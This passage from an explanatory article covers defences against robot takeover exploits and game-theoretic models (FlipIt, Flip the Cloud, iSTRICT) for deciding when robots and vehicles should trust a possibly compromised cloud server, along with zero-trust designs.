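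To spread, an attack has to reach a robot, get past its authentication, gain root access and then reach the next robot. Most defences block only one of these steps.

| Defence | Link it breaks | Effect on UniPwn | Effect on the 2026 Bluetooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique key for each robot | Using one robot's key on another | Would block strangers if the keys stayed secret | Already in place, but the cloud gave keys to strangers |
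| Ownership check in the cloud | Getting the key to someone else's robot | None, because every robot contained the key | Blocks the demonstrated route |
| Safe handling of set-up data | Turning a message into root access | Would prevent the takeover | Would prevent the takeover |
| Signed firmware, checked at every start | Keeping altered system software after a restart | Would not prevent the first takeover | Would not prevent the first takeover |
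| Separate Wi-Fi network | Reaching other computers | Would not stop spread by Bluetooth | Might keep a captured robot from asking the cloud for the next key |
| Bluetooth switched off | Reaching the robot by radio | Would block it | Would block it |

Unique keys help only if each one gives access to a single machine. Shark's robot vacuum cleaners each had their own certificate, but Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the permissions on each certificate let anyone who extracted it send commands to other vacuums through the cloud. A researcher used the certificate from one vacuum to take control of a second that he owned. Shark fixed this on its servers in July 2026, so owners did not have to install anything.

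A robot's maker can protect firmware updates by signing each one with a secret key, so that the robot installs only updates with a valid signature. Unitree's older Go1 instead relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from the file, according to *CVE-2025-45467* in the US National Vulnerability Database. A checksum can reveal accidental damage, but an attacker who changes the file can calculate a new one.

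Encrypting an update is not enough either if attackers can recover the key. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* reports that attackers could do this for all Unitree products as of 26 February 2026, so they could alter an update and a robot would still trust it. At that time, there was no publicly known way to install such an update without the owner noticing. Proper signatures would let robots reject altered updates, but would not have prevented either Bluetooth attack, because both exploited flaws in genuine software already running.

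Keeping robots on a separate network limits what a captured robot can do to other computers, and can stop it from sending status reports if the network also blocks internet access. This is less reliable against the 2026 attack, which could make the robot join a Wi-Fi network run by the attacker. Separation may also cut the robot off from cloud services and updates it needs.

Safe handling of set-up data is the only defence in the table that removes the cause of both takeovers, but owners must wait for the maker to provide it, which can take a long time. In a database launched in December 2026 by the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, only 127 of 255 robot flaws (about 50%) had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software.

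In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to connect the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks and disable Bluetooth. He adds that owners have to hack a Unitree robot to make it really secure.

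## Deciding when to trust a cloud service that may be compromised

A vehicle usually cannot tell whether its operator or an intruder controls the server that sends it commands, because both use the same link and the same valid keys. An intruder can misdirect a vehicle that always obeys the server, but a vehicle that never does loses the maps, traffic data and advice the server provides. Trust scores like those used between cars depend on past behaviour, which reveals little about a server that an intruder seized an hour ago.

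*Flip the Cloud* (Pawlick, Farhang and Zhu, 2015) analyses this choice using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The three players are an attacker, a defender who runs the server, and a vehicle that receives the server's commands. Each player has payoffs, numbers for how good or bad each outcome is for that player. The game is in equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

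### FlipIt, a secret contest for a server

The attacker and defender play FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) introduced. Either player can take control of the server at any time by making a move, but every move uses resources. The attacker might trick an employee into opening an infected file, while the defender might change the keys or reinstall the software. A player finds out who held the server only by making a move. Each player wants to hold the server for as much of the time as possible while using as few resources as possible.

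In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals after a random start. Suppose the defender moves at rate a and the attacker at a lower rate b. The defender's moves divide time into intervals of length 1/a, and the attacker moves in a fraction b/a of them. The attacker's move is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so on average the attacker holds the server for half of it. The attacker's share of the time is therefore

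(b/a) × 1/2 = b/(2a).

If the defender resets the server every 10 hours (a = 0.1 per hour) and the attacker breaks in every 20 hours (b = 0.05 per hour), the attacker controls the server 25% of the time.

These rates are an equilibrium if an attack costs as much as five hours of control is worth to the attacker, and a reset costs as much as two and a half hours of control is worth to the defender. The attacker then spends exactly what the control is worth, so attacking is no better than staying away. If the defender resets slightly more often, every attack loses money, and a rational attacker who knows this gives up.

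Frequent resets are practical for the defender only if each one takes little time and effort. In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues recommend virtual machines, which an administrator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. They also suggest splitting a secret key across several servers, so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

### When the vehicle should obey

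The vehicle and the server play a signalling game, in which the receiver sees a message but not what kind of sender it came from. The vehicle knows how often an attacker holds the server on average, but not who holds it now. Suppose that obeying a genuine command gains 2 compared with relying on its own controls, while obeying a hostile one costs 10. If the attacker holds the server for a share p of the time, the average gain from obeying is

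2 × (1 − p) − 10 × p = 2 − 12p.

This is positive only if p is below one sixth, or about 17%. At 25%, obeying loses 1 on average, so the vehicle should refuse. To bring b/(2a) below one sixth, the defender must move more than three times as often as the attacker. If the attacker breaks in every 20 hours, the defender must reset the server more often than once every 6 hours and 40 minutes.

*Flip the Cloud* applies this reasoning to a car that receives steering commands from a server. The car also calculates its own steering angle from its radar, lidar and cameras. If the commanded angle differs from its own by more than a set amount, the car treats the command as high-risk. The paper gives the equations for this car but reports no driving tests.

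The car cannot determine who sent a command from how risky the command is. If only attackers sent drastic commands, the car would ignore every drastic command, so an attacker does better by imitating the defender's commands. The car then cannot use an ordinary command to update p. The filter still helps because it limits how far a hostile command can turn the wheels.

### How trust changes the attacker's incentives

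The two games affect each other because FlipIt determines how often commands are hostile, and the vehicle's response determines how much the server is worth to an attacker. When both games are in equilibrium at once, Pawlick and colleagues call the combined solution a Gestalt equilibrium.

In the example, neither always obeying nor always refusing is a stable strategy for the vehicle. If it always obeys, the attacker's share is 25%, so it should refuse. If it always refuses, the attacker has no reason to break in, so it could safely obey. Its only stable strategy is to obey some commands at random. The table assumes that the defender values the server equally in the first and last rows, because other customers also use it.

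| Vehicle's behaviour | Attacker breaks in | Defender resets | Attacker's share | Vehicle's best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every command | Every 20 hours | Every 10 hours | 25% | Refuse |
| Refuses every command | Never | No need | 0% | Obey |
| Obeys two thirds at random | Every 45 hours | Every 15 hours | 17% | Either |

In the last row, the vehicle gains nothing on average from the server, because hostile commands harm it as much as genuine ones help it. The deterrence mainly benefits the defender, who needs fewer resets.

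The result also depends on the defender's other customers. If the server became a third less valuable to the defender as well, both players would move less often, but the attacker's share would stay at 25%.

### Two vehicles and six sources

*Flip the Cloud* did not show when an equilibrium exists or how to derive the payoffs from a vehicle's motion. *iSTRICT* (Pawlick, Chen and Zhu, 2018) addressed both questions and extended the model to several cloud services. Each service has its own FlipIt game, but the vehicle decides which to trust in a single signalling game, because data from all of them affects the same controller.

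The paper presents a proof that an equilibrium exists under five assumptions about the payoffs. In equilibrium, the vehicle never completely ignores a service, and the attacker's share never exceeds the vehicle's trust threshold, however few resources an attack takes. This limit holds only because the attacker loses interest, and nothing in the model physically keeps an attacker out.

The researchers tested iSTRICT in a simulation of two vehicles that steer towards fixed positions 8 units apart. The vehicles estimate their positions and angles from six sources. Two of these, a camera on one vehicle and a rangefinder on the other, are local and always trusted. The other four, a GPS receiver and a magnetic compass on each vehicle, may be compromised. In the paper's example, attacking a compass costs $10,000 or more, compared with $2,000 or less for a GPS source. In equilibrium, the vehicles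 therefore always trust the compasses and only have to decide whether to trust the GPS data.

A Kalman filter combines the measurements, as in the drones described earlier. The vehicles classify a GPS reading as high-risk if it differs from the filter's prediction by more than 10 units. The controller then chooses the steering that minimises a penalty, which rises with the vehicles' deviation from their targets and with the amount of steering. The researchers ran each case ten times.

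| False GPS data | Vehicles' response | Average cost | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors | Use everything | 191,000 | 97,000–426,000 |
| Large errors | Reject high-risk readings | 43,000 | 42,000–43,000 |
| Small errors that pass the filter | Use low-risk readings | 93,000 | 51,000–125,000 |
| Small errors, more frequent on one source | Use low-risk readings | 923,000 | 94,000–4,183,000 |
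| Small errors, more frequent on one source | Ignore that source | 133,000 | 120,000–144,000 |
| Small errors, more frequent on one source | Use that source at random | 137,000 | 123,000–151,000 |

Without the filter, the vehicles came within about 4 units of each other. The filter removed the large errors, but an attacker who switched to small ones still more than doubled the cost.

In the last three cases, new malware makes one GPS source easier to attack, and the attacker's share of it rises from 3% to 10%. The vehicles nearly collided when they kept using that source. Pawlick and colleagues report that ignoring it, or using it only some of the time, reduced the cost at least sixfold. Three extreme runs account for most of that difference. The median cost fell by less than half, from about 245,000 to 135,000, when the vehicles ignored the source. The extreme runs still matter, because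 a safety system exists mainly to prevent rare disasters.

If the vehicles ignored the source, the attacker would leave, the vehicles would trust it again and the attacks would resume. The paper predicts that this cycle would repeat indefinitely and proposes trusting the source at random instead. However, it assumes that an ignored message is worth nothing to either the attacker or the defender. Random trust then reduces the source's value to both by the same proportion, so the attacker's share under the FlipIt formula stays at 10%. The proposed equilibrium, and the general proof that relies on the same step, therefore seem to hold only if the defender has some other reason to protect the source.

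### Unknown payoffs and attackers who adapt

The trust threshold depends heavily on how much harm a hostile command can do. The limits below assume a gain of 2 from a genuine command.

| Cost of obeying a hostile command | Highest acceptable hostile share | Defender's moves per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 17% | 3 |
| 50 | 4% | 13 |
| 200 | 1% | about 50 |

A robotaxi could reasonably accept a pickup address from a server that it should not trust to report whether a junction is clear, so a single trust threshold for the whole server is too crude.

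The attacker's payoffs are even harder to estimate. Secret break-ins leave little data, so iSTRICT estimates their frequency from what an attacker would gain and spend. A wrong guess about the attacker's motives therefore produces a wrong estimate of the risk. Later versions of FlipIt relax some of these assumptions. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a player's moves during the game, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) adds insiders with their own preferences.

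The model also assumes that an attacker gains nothing when the vehicle refuses to obey. That is wrong for an attacker who wants to stop a fleet. The robotaxi failures in San Francisco and Wuhan showed how much disruption stationary cars can cause. Such an attacker would keep attacking no matter how little the vehicles trusted the server.

Regular resets are also risky if the attacker can find out when they happen, because an attacker who breaks in immediately after each reset controls the server almost all the time. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend varying the interval between resets, whereas the common rule for passwords is to change them every 90 days.

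Random timing also has a drawback, because some gaps between resets will be long. If the resets in the earlier example came at completely random times, still averaging one every ten hours, an attacker who broke in every 20 hours would hold the server 43% of the time instead of 25%. To keep that share below one sixth, the defender would need about six resets per attack instead of three. However, learning the time of the last reset would no longer help the attacker, as van Dijk and colleagues proved.

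### Shared weaknesses and slow learning

iSTRICT treats the contest for each service as separate, so it leaves out shared weaknesses like those described earlier. If one stolen login opens two services, comparing them reveals nothing. The two GPS sources in the test could have this problem, because one spoofing transmitter can mislead both. FlipIt also fits spoofing poorly, since resetting a server does not stop a false radio signal.

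*FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) summarises the game FlipThem, in which an attacker needs to control either all of several resources or just one, depending on the version. Needing all of them favours the defender, as when a key is split across servers. A vehicle that can be misled by any one of its services is easier to attack, because the attacker needs to control only one.

Long-run averages also don't show that hostile commands come in runs. In the first FlipIt example, the attacker keeps control for an average of five hours after each break-in, and every command sent in that time is hostile. Trusting commands at random does little to protect a single vehicle during such a run. A vehicle that obeys two thirds of commands has only a 0.4% chance of refusing five hostile ones in a row.

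It is also unclear how long real players would take to reach equilibrium. In an example with four services, iSTRICT's algorithm settled in four rounds, but each round was a calculation in which the players responded to each other's known strategies. A real defender has to learn from events. If an attacker breaks in every 20 hours, 30 break-ins take 25 days, and the defender may not notice them all.

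In *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a related game about honeypots, which are decoy computers that lure attackers. Each player repeatedly chooses the best response to what the other side has done so far. The researchers proved that this process eventually reaches the defender's best equilibrium if the share of decoys stays close to its ideal value. The proof does not guarantee that this happens before an attacker causes harm.

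### Checking every request

Many recent designs use zero trust, which means checking every request, even those from inside the organisation's own network. The US standards institute NIST set out the approach, and *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives its principle as "never trust, always verify". A policy engine uses the evidence about each request to decide whether to allow it.

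Ge and Zhu (2024), in *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, connect this approach to the earlier games. They argue that a system should grant, reduce or withdraw trust based on the behaviour it observes, while expecting attackers to manipulate what it observes. They suggest using AI to make these assessments faster, but warn that people may not be able to understand the AI's decisions.

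Continual checks matter because an attacker can take over a machine after it has proved its identity. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) describes drones that avoid suspicion by behaving well at first, then attack. It recommends that a swarm keep assessing its members and pool their observations. The problem from the signalling game remains, because the others cannot detect an attacker who behaves exactly like an honest participant.

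The evidence for trusting a machine can also disappear when nothing is wrong with it. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) describes an inspection drone that starts on a private 5G network, which verifies its identity and software. When the drone flies out of coverage and switches to a simpler long-range radio, its trust score drops sharply. The question in the paper is how much trust is enough for the drone to continue. The payoff calculation suggests that this should depend on the task. A weakly verified link might be good enough for a battery report but not for a new route.

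Refusing a request can be dangerous too. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proposes choosing among restrictions by their effect on the physical process. Its design first rules out any response that would break a fixed safety condition, then ranks the rest by the remaining cyber risk and the consequences of the restriction itself. It handles commands and measurements separately, so an operator could block a suspicious command without cutting off the sensor data that keeps a machine stable.

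Some of these checks are practical on small machines. In *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets* (2026), a security chip confirmed a small wheeled robot's identity before it joined the network, adding 314 milliseconds to its start-up time. But when an attack flooded the network, the robot steered late and strayed far from its path. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* describes zero trust as still an open research problem for small drones with little computing power and tight time limits.

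Carmakers can introduce zero trust in stages. *Lightweight Zero Trust via Automotive SDN* (2026) proposes starting with fixed rules for communication inside the car, which are already being deployed in vehicles close to production. A later stage would let the manufacturer replace keys and exclude compromised control units remotely. In FlipIt's terms, the defender's moves would then take less effort, so the manufacturer could make them more often.

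A vehicle can refuse a server's commands only if it can drive safely without them. Ali and colleagues call for certified local fallback, meaning onboard control that engineers have shown to be safe when the cloud fails. They list its certification as an open problem. How well this fallback works also changes the trust threshold. In the original example, suppose better onboard control improves the result of refusing by 1. Obeying a genuine command then gains 1, while obeying a hostile one loses 11. The highest acceptable hostile share falls from one sixth to one twelfth, so the vehicle can stop relying on a suspicious server sooner.
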